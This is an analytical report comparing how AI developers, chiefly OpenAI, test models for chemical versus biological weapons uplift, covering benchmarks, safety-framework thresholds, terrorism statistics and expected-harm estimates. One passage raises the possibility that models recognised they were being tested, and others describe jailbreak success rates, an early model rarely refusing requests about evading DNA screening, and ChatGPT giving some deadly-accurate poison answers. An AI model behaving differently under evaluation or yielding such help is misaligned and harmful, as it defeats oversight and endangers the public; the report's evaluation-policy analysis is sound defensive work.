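A trial in which people do the practical work would answer some of these doubts. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier uplift studies with human participants, published between 2023 and 2026. Three took place in a laboratory, with 8, 10 and 153 people, and all three were about biology. The only study on the list that clearly covered chemical weapons was a 2024 trial by the AI developer Anthropic. It involved 30 experts and a mixture of CBRN topics, and found no significant uplift.

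The largest of the biology trials suggests that good written advice does not necessarily lead to good practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing viruses. Of those with a language model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks (probably four of 77 people), compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (probably five of 76). Models were already scoring well on written biology tests at the time.

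The trial had nine successes in total, too few to show much about small effects on completion. Gupta and colleagues also list a modest benefit for the model group at intermediate stages. The models of mid-2025 may therefore have helped beginners get further into the work without helping more of them finish.

This result may not apply to chemistry, where written help may be more useful. But chemical work has its own difficulties that cause beginners to fail, and it can injure them.

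## How do developers test and report chemical capability compared with biological capability?

Developers test models on biology far more than on chemistry. In three detailed model reports from spring 2025, only one of the 19 sets of questions on chemical and biological risk was about chemistry. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ten biological tests and no chemical ones, then rated it in a category that covers both. OpenAI's policy is to judge the whole category by biological tests. That makes sense if models improve at biology and chemistry together, but biological tests alone can't show whether they do.

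### Counting the tests

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti looked at the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed for their time, so other companies were probably publishing less detail. They compared only benchmarks, leaving out uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model.

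The review sorts the benchmarks under twelve labels. Eleven are purely biological, with questions on topics such as failed virology experiments, DNA cloning and biological weapons. The twelfth is WMDP, and Google used both its chemistry and its biology questions. Some labels combine several sets of questions, which the table below counts separately. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the second of which covers a model for life science research.

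| Model | Report published | Biological tests | Chemical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 5 | 1 (WMDP-Chem) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | October 2026 | 8 | 0 |

The number of tests is a crude measure of attention, because tests vary in size. One of Anthropic's biological tests has only 33 questions, less than a tenth as many as WMDP-Chem. The last two rows overlap, because OpenAI used seven of the same tests for both models. Three of the five reports are OpenAI's, so the table is better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry. It doesn't show how Anthropic and Google test their late-2026 models.

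Still, the gap is too wide to come from the counting method. The benchmarks also understate Anthropic's work on biology, since McCaslin and colleagues mention that the company ran a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning biological weapons.

Some other developers, including xAI and Meta, publish a chemistry score from WMDP-Chem, the test Google used. Recent models score too high on it for the result to be very reassuring.

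### What the reports leave out

The reviewers judged the three reports against STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues drew up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance:** which threat the test relates to, what result would be worrying, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and marking:** how many questions there are, how the marking criteria were written and checked, and how far the markers agreed.
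- **Running the model:** the exact version, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get its best performance.
- **Results:** typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Comparison:** how people did on the test, or why a human comparison wouldn't make sense.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concludes, what evidence would prove that conclusion wrong, and how long staff had to study the results before release.

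Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Two of the three reviewers independently assessed most tests, and all three settled disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly. No report met any of the other seven. No developer included a sample question, fully described how it got the model to perform, or stated what finding would overturn its conclusions. Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons, for example, are private, and without a sample a reader can't tell whether they test factual knowledge or planning.

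The only chemistry result in the three reports is Google DeepMind's, and it is among the worst documented. No test in Google's report met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, even counting those met only partly. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20, and Anthropic's met 11 of 23. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which shows that the model had improved but not how capable it was. When the reviewers added experts' scores from other papers, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

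The reviewers give a virology test as another example of how reporting can mislead. OpenAI ran it with one correct option per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden a real improvement. WMDP-Chem also has one correct option per question, so its format may be hiding progress too.

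STREAM (ChemBio) can't correct the imbalance between chemistry and biology, because McCaslin and colleagues designed it to judge how well developers report their tests, not which tests they choose. A developer could describe ten biological benchmarks perfectly, run no chemical ones, and still do well. The criterion that comes closest to addressing this is whether developers connect their overall conclusions to the evidence.

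### One category for two kinds of weapon

Developers also often combine chemical and biological weapons in their safety policies. In their 2025 policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind grouped chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and Meta grouped them with biological ones.

OpenAI is the most explicit about how it groups chemical and biological capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks "Biological and Chemical" capability as one category with two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is what those novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse.

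Amazon's study found no material uplift in chemical attack plans. It is the closest published test of that threshold for chemistry, because its participants fit OpenAI's description of a novice. But Amazon tested its own model and compared it with present-day search engines instead of the tools of 2021.

OpenAI would classify a model as Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole production of "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human help. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

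OpenAI's definition of this level mostly leaves out chemistry. Its example of a new threat is a biological agent, and its rule about automated production mentions only biology. Read literally, that rule would not cover a model that could run a laboratory and make a known nerve agent on its own, though OpenAI would probably not ignore such a model. The OPCW's advisers worried about much the same capability when they examined cloud laboratories and AI planning tools.

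In a footnote, OpenAI explains how it decides whether a model has reached either threshold. It promises safeguards against both kinds of threat, but says it "will prioritize Biological capability evaluations and these will be used as indicators" for the category. Its stated reason is that biological threats could be more severe. The GPT-6 Astra card repeats this almost word for word, so the rule was still in force in September 2026.

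OpenAI also kept its priority on testing biology first in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and EU law. OpenAI's 2025 policy aims to prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has a much lower threshold, covering single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chemical attack could reach that threshold much more easily, yet OpenAI gives the same reason for this priority.

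OpenAI first treated a release as High in this category in July 2025. The release was ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision a precaution. Its explanation described the High threshold in terms of severe *biological* harm, though its policy also covers chemical threats.

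GPT-6 Astra is also rated High. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, have the same rating, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026).

### The tests behind GPT-6 Astra's rating

OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for novices is learning practical laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and fixing failed experiments, so it uses four tests of those skills to judge whether a model is High. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, usually the score that only about one in five experts would beat. That is a harder standard than the average score of ChemBench's volunteers.

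Astra refused some questions because of its safety training, so OpenAI also gives a second score that counts each refusal as correct. This score is meant to be an upper limit on what the model could do without that training.

| Test | Questions | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
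| ProtocolQA (faults in published procedures) | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (faults in unpublished procedures) | 156 | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four, but the result on tacit knowledge depends on how it treats refusals. The percentages imply that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. Without the refused questions, its score would be

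38 / (60 − 16) ≈ 0.86, or 86%,

which is still above 80%. Models may refuse the harder questions more often, though. To reach 80% of the full set, Astra would have needed 48 correct answers, and so 10 of the 16 it refused. That seems likely for a model that got most of the others right, but the test doesn't prove it.

OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests on which Astra passed the threshold, those on tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures, are saturated or close to it, and it may retire both. It calls the High rating precautionary and says laboratory studies could eventually change that rating.

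Four more tests are for the Critical threshold. They ask the model to predict, from laboratory data:

- how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will package themselves;
- how mutations change the function of a human protein;
- which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter;
- how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve.

Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, including the protein test, where it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls these thresholds preliminary. The other two of the ten tests are older ones on designing proteins and DNA, which OpenAI reported one last time before retiring them.

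Some of OpenAI's tests of Astra's safeguards also omit chemistry. For example, OpenAI uses a fixed set of hostile prompts to check whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful help, and these prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity.

### Can biological tests stand in for chemical ones?

OpenAI's severity argument is a reason to test biology first. But biological tests are a useful indicator for chemistry only if a model that scores low in biology would also be weak at dangerous chemistry.

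This is fairly plausible for the High threshold. Finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure takes careful reading, knowledge of what normally goes wrong and a sense of which explanation is most likely, and those skills are useful in any laboratory. The AI Security Institute also found that models had overtaken its experts at troubleshooting in both chemistry and biology.

But chemical and biological abilities could improve at different speeds. Amazon's experts rated the model's teaching much higher in chemistry than in biology, although a different panel judged each subject. If models become good at teaching chemistry before biology, biological tests would give a late warning about chemistry.

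The delay would matter little for OpenAI's flagship models, because they already get the safeguards that come with a High rating. It would matter more for a smaller or specialised model that was strong in chemistry but scored just below the biological thresholds.

The indicator is much weaker for the Critical threshold. OpenAI's four Critical tests are reasonable proxies for dangerous biological design, but they provide almost no evidence about new chemical threats. Predicting how a virus will evolve has little to do with designing a new toxic molecule or planning how to make it, so a model could fail all four tests and still be excellent at synthesis planning.

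In the contents of the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum, OpenAI lists medicinal chemistry under "Beneficial Capability Evaluations". The eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", in the part on dangerous capabilities, are all biological. Medicinal chemists design molecules to act on the body, so a good result in their subject would be more relevant to chemical weapons than a prediction about bat coronaviruses, though it wouldn't show that a model is dangerous.

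The pattern seems to have continued with GPT-6.2. The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has headings for the tests used to assess High and Critical biological capabilities, but no matching ones for chemistry. Chemistry appears in the heading for threat modelling, where a developer works out how people might misuse a model. OpenAI is evidently considering chemical threats, even though it doesn't use chemical tests to set the rating.

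The card also includes some exploratory tests, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of them. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished biology experiments will support. In another, it carries out a simulated laboratory project to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms. In the third, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new prediction methods in computational biology. This test is the closest to chemistry because one of its five topics is the properties of molecules.

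*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reports that the new models did slightly worse on the High-level biological tests and slightly better on the Critical ones. Their dangerous abilities may have levelled off, or the results could reflect saturated tests or more refusals. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, which is the explanation that worries thezvi. Whichever explanation is right, these results don't show whether the models got better at chemistry.

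### What outside testers add

The AI Security Institute already has much of what OpenAI's card lacks for chemistry. The experts' scores on its private Chemistry QA questions could serve as thresholds, like OpenAI's biological ones. But the Institute published its results as trends across many models, which are less useful for assessing one new release.

Scale AI's DualChem gives developers a newer alternative to WMDP-Chem, and one that can still separate strong models from one another.

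Early access let a specialist, SecureBio, find a flaw in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio tested the model for more than two weeks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

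SecureBio specialises in biology, so someone else would have to look for a similar weakness in the chemical safeguards. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The corresponding figures are 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

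## Why did biology get more attention than chemistry, and was that justified?

OpenAI said it tested biology first because a biological attack could do more harm. That is a good reason to spend most of the effort on biology, since an infectious disease can spread around the world and a chemical can't. It is a much weaker reason to run no chemical tests, because attackers have used chemicals far more often than biological agents. A developer that already has many biological tests would also probably learn more from its first chemical test than from another biological one.

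### Four explanations for the imbalance

The severity explanation is the best documented because OpenAI gave it in its 2025 safety policy and repeated it in 2026. Other developers may have had other reasons.

Another explanation is that biology had more people ready to do the work. COVID-19 had made pandemics a priority for governments, and biosecurity researchers could supply staff, funding and tests. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes an early example of their influence. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container of test tubes to a government building beside the White House. He told officials that the contents could start a pandemic if assembled properly, and that a chatbot had given him the recipe.

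OpenAI also drew heavily on biologists. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), experts on biosecurity and bioterrorism helped shape its understanding of the threat, and people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check its test data. The claim that their involvement caused the neglect of chemistry is conjecture, since OpenAI may have recruited them because it had already decided to put biology first.

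*Mind the Chemical Gap*, an article on a blog about open-source intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, blames a "proxy habit". It argues that evaluators reasonably began with biology, and that the shared "chem-bio" label then led them to treat biological results as evidence about both subjects. OpenAI did merge the two to some extent. Its 2025 post on biology defines a High capability "for biology" as one that helps novices create "biological or chemical threats", and it has a rule that biological tests serve as indicators for the combined category. But OpenAI adopted that rule openly and gave a reason for it, so the label can't have been the whole cause there. The label may have mattered more to readers, who could easily assume that a "chem-bio" rating rested on some chemistry.

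Finally, chemical weapons were already covered by a treaty with an inspectorate, the OPCW, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent body. Developers may have thought that others were handling the risk of chemical weapons, though this is conjecture and OpenAI's stated reason doesn't mention it. It would be a poor justification, because the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and its advisers didn't publish their report on the subject until March 2026, after developers had settled on biological tests.

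### The case for putting biology first

The amount of a chemical that somebody makes and releases limits the harm it can do. An attacker who wants to hurt twice as many people needs roughly twice as much, or a better way of spreading it. An infectious disease doesn't work like that. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to

2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000

new cases in the twentieth round of infection, and the amount that the attacker started with hardly matters. Immunity, treatment and people's caution slow real epidemics, but COVID-19 still killed millions. No chemical attack by a terrorist group has come anywhere near that.

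The lack of past examples is not very reassuring either. No terrorist is known to have started a pandemic in the 35 years from 1990 to 2024. But if the chance of it happening were 8% in every one of those years, the chance of getting through all 35 without one would still be

0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

A clean record would therefore be only just surprising if the yearly chance were 8%, and we can't use it to tell a yearly chance of one in a hundred from one in a million. Almost all of it also predates capable AI models. Peter Bergen, who studies terrorism, makes a similar point in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1962 warning against the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

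Severity also affects how much a developer can do after a mistake. If a model turns out to have helped with a chemical attack, the developer can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards before the next one. After a pandemic has begun, the same steps would come too late for most of the victims.

This argument is strong, but it covers only part of biology. Anthrax and ricin, a poison from castor beans, rarely if ever spread from person to person. With agents like these, the quantity used limits the harm, much as it does with chemicals. The severity argument justifies tests about contagious viruses, which make up a good deal of OpenAI's set, better than it justifies a general preference for biology.

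### What attackers have used

The main reply to the severity argument is that likelihood matters too. START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, keeps the most useful public records for judging likelihood. Binder's *Pick Your POICN* introduced START's database of Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), which had 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a later version with 593 events up to 2024, including plots that never became attacks. These events had, or may have had, an ideological motive. A newer database covers 71 purely criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023.

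| Type of event | Number | Involved a chemical agent | Involved a biological agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological, including plots | 593 | 76.9% | 22.3% |
| Ideological, attacks and attempts only | 284 | 83.5% | 9.9% |
| Criminal, including plots | 71 | 62% | 40.8% |
| Criminal, attacks and attempts only | 48 | 81.3% | 18.7% |

The first three rows don't add up to 100% because some events involved several kinds of agent and others involved radiological or nuclear material. Among ideological attacks, about 237 used a chemical agent and 28 a biological one, a ratio of more than eight to one. The biological count overstates the use of pathogens, because about half of the biological events, plots included, involved toxins, as did every biological attack since 2011.

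Most of the attacks were not very deadly. Binder counts 546 known deaths from the agents themselves, about two per attack, and at least 5,845 injuries over the whole period. Only 65 of the 284 attacks are known to have killed anyone, though for another 28 there is too little public information to tell.

The attacks also haven't happened at a steady rate. The first surge, in the early 1990s, came from Aum Shinrikyo, and later ones came from al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of the attacks took place in or around an active insurgency. One group accounts for 22 of the events in 1998, all reported by the Chinese government. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any kind, and all the attacks since 2021 have been in Ukraine and Russia. Dividing 237 chemical attacks by 35 years gives an average of nearly seven a year, which is too high for recent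 years and little help in forecasting attacks in any particular country.

The databases rely on public sources, so they probably miss events in countries where courts and newspapers publish less. The United States has the most events, and Binder thinks the openness of its legal system explains much of its large share of identified attackers. This uneven coverage weakens comparisons between countries more than the comparison between chemistry and biology.

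### Does frequency show where AI would help?

Chemical attacks are common partly because simple ones are easy. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine, which is widely available for treating water. A model adds little to an attack that people can already carry out without it, however often such attacks occur. Criminal cases also suggest that attackers can kill without advanced training. In START's records, twelve individuals each carried out plots that killed at least five people, 203 in total, and only one of them is known to have had an advanced education.

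START's data on individuals also gives some support to the focus on biology. Of 541 people who used or pursued these weapons, 45% were interested in a biological agent, although slightly over half of those wanted toxins. In a separate database of ideological attacks, biological agents appear in only about 10% of cases. The comparison is rough because the databases don't cover the same events, but it suggests that more people want biological weapons than manage to use them, so a model that removed some of the difficulty could matter a lot.

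Chemical attacks could become deadlier too, however. A former CIA officer who worked against the Iraqi chlorine bombers told Bergen that people were dying in the blasts but "nobody is dying from chlorine". Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, yet according to CTC Sentinel it produced only weak mustard gas. These groups had motive, money and presumably some supplies, so better technical advice might have made their attacks much worse. But it might have made little difference if equipment or the pressure of fighting a war was holding them back.

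If likelihood alone decided what to test, tests of whether models help with ordinary bombs would come well ahead of chemical tests, so people who argue from likelihood also have to explain why they would stop at chemistry. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the focus on weapons of mass destruction neglects the more obvious danger of guns and explosives, with which terrorists kill thousands of people every year. Bergen reports a study in which 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of the uses they described involved weapons of mass destruction.

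Chemical attacks are more likely than pandemics and potentially worse than most shootings, but they are neither the most likely threat nor the most severe. This may be one more reason they get overlooked, though that is speculation.

### The poison queries

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, starting in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). According to the Journal's unnamed sources, experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities.

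This is some of the only public evidence of what people who may have bad intentions ask chatbots. It supports the argument from likelihood, but less strongly than it first seems to.

"Poisons" is not the same as "chemical weapons". According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, the queries included ricin, which is covered by both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. People who ask about poisons may want to kill a relative, write a novel or satisfy their curiosity, and probably few want to attack a crowd. Hundreds of people are also a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

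It is also unclear how OpenAI found the queries, which affects how many of them were about chemistry. The monitoring it described in June 2025 looked for suspicious "bio-related activity". If the queries came from that monitoring, it could have missed purely chemical ones, and the true share of chemistry would be higher. If OpenAI searched for words such as "poison", the sample would overstate chemistry's share. Pearl reports that OpenAI told the Journal it can disrupt attempts to obtain harmful *biological* information. That is an odd reassurance when most of the queries were about poisons, though the wording may be the Journal's.

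### An expected-harm example

Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Decisions about testing models should depend on how much models increase that chance, since attacks that would happen anyway are not a reason to test a model.

The assumptions below use invented numbers. Suppose that, without good safeguards, models would add a 1 in 10 chance each year of a chemical attack that kills 50 people. The figure of 50 favors the case for chemistry, since the average attack in START's data killed about two. Suppose also that a deliberately caused pandemic would kill 10 million people, and consider three estimates of how much models add to its likelihood.

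| Invented scenario | Extra chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 1 in 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Pandemic, high estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| Pandemic, break-even estimate | 1 in 2 million | 10 million | 5 |
| Pandemic, low estimate | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1 |

The high estimate makes biology 20 times as important as chemistry, while the low estimate makes chemistry five times as important as biology. The two are equally important if models add a 1 in 2 million chance of a pandemic each year, so anyone who ranks chemistry first has to be confident that models add less than that. Such confidence is hard to justify, because experts can't measure chances this small and the 35-year record doesn't rule out much larger ones.

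*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a similar approach for catastrophic terrorism, but with verbal ratings instead of numbers. It examines how AI might change three components of expected harm and finds a "meaningful increase" overall, though the true effect could be lower or significantly higher, particularly for biological terrorism. Biological terrorism therefore has both the largest uncertainty and the largest possible damage, which supports putting biology first.

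But a developer can test both subjects, choosing one test at a time, and the first few tests on a subject usually teach it more than later ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new test lets the developer prevent half of the remaining harm in that subject. With the high estimate, the first biological test would prevent 50 expected deaths a year, the second 25, and so on, down to about 3.1 for the fifth and 1.6 for the sixth. A first chemical test would prevent 2.5, so the developer should run five biological tests and then a chemical one.

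OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra ten biological tests and no chemical ones. Assuming a higher biological risk could justify that split. If models added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic each year, the expected harm would be 10,000 deaths a year, and the developer should run eleven biological tests before the first chemical one. That risk estimate is pessimistic but not absurd. The calculation also assumes that every test adds something new. When several tests cover the same skill, as OpenAI's troubleshooting tests partly do, or when a test is saturated, later tests prevent fewer deaths, and the chemical test should move up the list.

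The case for some chemical testing is therefore fairly robust, but the case for testing chemistry as much as biology depends on a low estimate of pandemic risk that nobody can defend.

Falsifiable forecasts would help narrow these estimates. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Stephen Casper and colleagues, ends with nine such predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack might happen. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to them. It is useful because it treats a chemical attack as a possibility in its own right. But even if the first attack is chemical, that wouldn't refute the severity argument, because the most common kind of attack is likely to come first and the worst kind may come much later.

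### The case for separate chemical tests

Hersman and Nelson argue that pandemic viruses are "not an adequate proxy" for other threats, because making and using a chemical weapon involves different technical steps from making and using a virus. They want separate tests for each. They also criticize some companies for publishing tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks.

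Production is probably the most important difference. A virus multiplies by itself, but somebody has to make every gram of a chemical, and methods that work on a small scale often fail on a larger one. Aum's chemists struggled with large-scale production. Self-replication makes pathogens more dangerous. It also makes biological tests less informative about chemistry, because there is little reason for them to measure whether a model can help someone increase production, as a chemical test should.

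A test of chemical weapons risk should measure abilities more than knowledge of particular substances. Questions about 500 dangerous chemicals would mostly measure recall. A chemical's danger also depends on the amount, how people are exposed to it and its intended use, and there are so many possible molecules that any list would leave most of them out. Testing whether a model can plan, troubleshoot and improve a process would be more informative, and testers can do this with harmless substances.

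Some of the evidence chemists use isn't text, such as spectra or a mixture that looks wrong. Models have been unreliable with complicated spectra, so a text-only test could overestimate how much they help in practice. It could also underestimate a model that is good with images.

Who writes the tests also matters. Biologists can design a sound evaluation and know a good deal of chemistry, but they are more likely than chemists to think of pathogens first and to miss the ways chemical work goes wrong. How much this has distorted existing tests is unknown.

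*Mind the Chemical Gap* proposes a benchmark to test whether a model can help an analyst detect a secret weapons programme from public information such as customs records and satellite images. According to the article, existing chemical benchmarks test only whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, reasons about it or refuses to discuss it. The new benchmark would mix documented cases with innocent ones that look similar, and would score models partly on false alarms.

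False alarms matter because illegal programmes are rare. In an invented example, one of 1,000 chemical plants is making weapons. A model with a 90% chance of flagging that plant and a 5% chance of flagging each of the others would raise about 50 false alarms. About 98% of its alarms would be wrong, even though its overall accuracy would be about 95%.

Such a benchmark would help the OPCW, but it wouldn't show a developer whether its model helps attackers, so it doesn't fill the gap in the model reports. The article expresses high confidence that testers measure chemical risk less well than biological risk, moderate confidence in its remedy, and low to moderate confidence that the remedy would improve results for defenders. It also describes the OPCW advisers' report as the first treaty-level acknowledgement of the problem. That claim needs better evidence, because the commentary cited for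 it dates from November 2025, about four months before the report came out.

### Objections to separate tests

The most common objection to separate chemical tests is the severity argument, that chemistry should have lower priority if nobody knows a way to do as much harm with chemicals as with a pandemic. People who want separate tests can accept this, because lower priority would still leave room for a few tests, and the abilities that only chemical tests measure would still matter.

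Another objection is that chemical misuse will mostly mean poisoning individuals, which falls well below the mass-casualty events covered by companies' catastrophic-risk policies. The poison queries give this some support. Chemical tests would still be useful, but they may need to measure help with small-scale crimes as well as large attacks. Developers would then need to decide how much help is acceptable, and a policy written in terms of thousands of deaths gives them little guidance.

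Another argument for giving chemistry less attention is that bad planning and practical laboratory problems have made even determined chemical terrorists fairly ineffective. But models are getting better at planning and troubleshooting, so this argument is strongest if the real obstacles are production equipment and delivery. Amazon's study found that one model did not materially improve chemical attack plans, which supports the argument, at least for beginners.

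Hersman and Nelson also argue that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be "rehearsing" for a biological one. START's data offers limited support for this. In 51 of the 593 events, the plotters explored both chemical and biological agents. But of 32 plots that the people involved are known to have abandoned, 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons. Someone who fails at a chemical plot may be at least as likely to turn to a bomb as to a virus, though the database can't settle this because it would not include most people who only considered an attack.

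### Would one threshold protect against both?

Developers have a good practical argument for combining the two subjects. Once a model's biological ability passes OpenAI's High threshold, the promised safeguards cover chemical threats too, so a chemical test would not change which safeguards apply. OpenAI's flagship models have already passed that threshold.

Some evidence suggests that the chemical safeguards hold up. In Gray Swan's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a single attempt was less likely to get past the safeguards for chemical weapons than those for biological weapons. This is one company's measurement of a few models, but one would expect the opposite result if OpenAI had forgotten about chemistry.

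The reply fails for a smaller or specialised model that falls just short in biology. It also fails if the safeguards don't recognise chemical requests. The safeguards OpenAI described in June 2025 focused almost entirely on biology, from the monitors to the specialists who tested them. Such monitors would probably detect a request about a toxin, but they might miss a question about an industrial process for making a chemical weapon.

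Developers can also lower a rating. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* repeats the Journal's claim that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn. It is unclear what evidence led to the change or how it affected the safeguards. But when biological tests decide a rating that covers both fields, a developer could conclude that a model is less dangerous in biology than it had feared and relax the chemical safeguards too, without having tested any chemistry.

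Models that anyone can download are harder to safeguard because users can undo much of the refusal training. The developer's main safeguards are withholding the model or removing dangerous knowledge before release. Removing biological knowledge doesn't address chemistry, and The WMDP Benchmark, which tested this method, did not try to remove chemical knowledge. Developers need to know how dangerous a model's chemical knowledge is before release, because they can't add a filter once people have downloaded the model.

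A shared threshold for biology and chemistry would be safer if worrying results in either could raise the rating and only reassuring results in both could lower it. This would need at least one chemical test that isn't saturated, with a worrying score set in advance. DualChem might work, since the best models still get about a third of its questions wrong, but nobody has yet proposed what that score should be.
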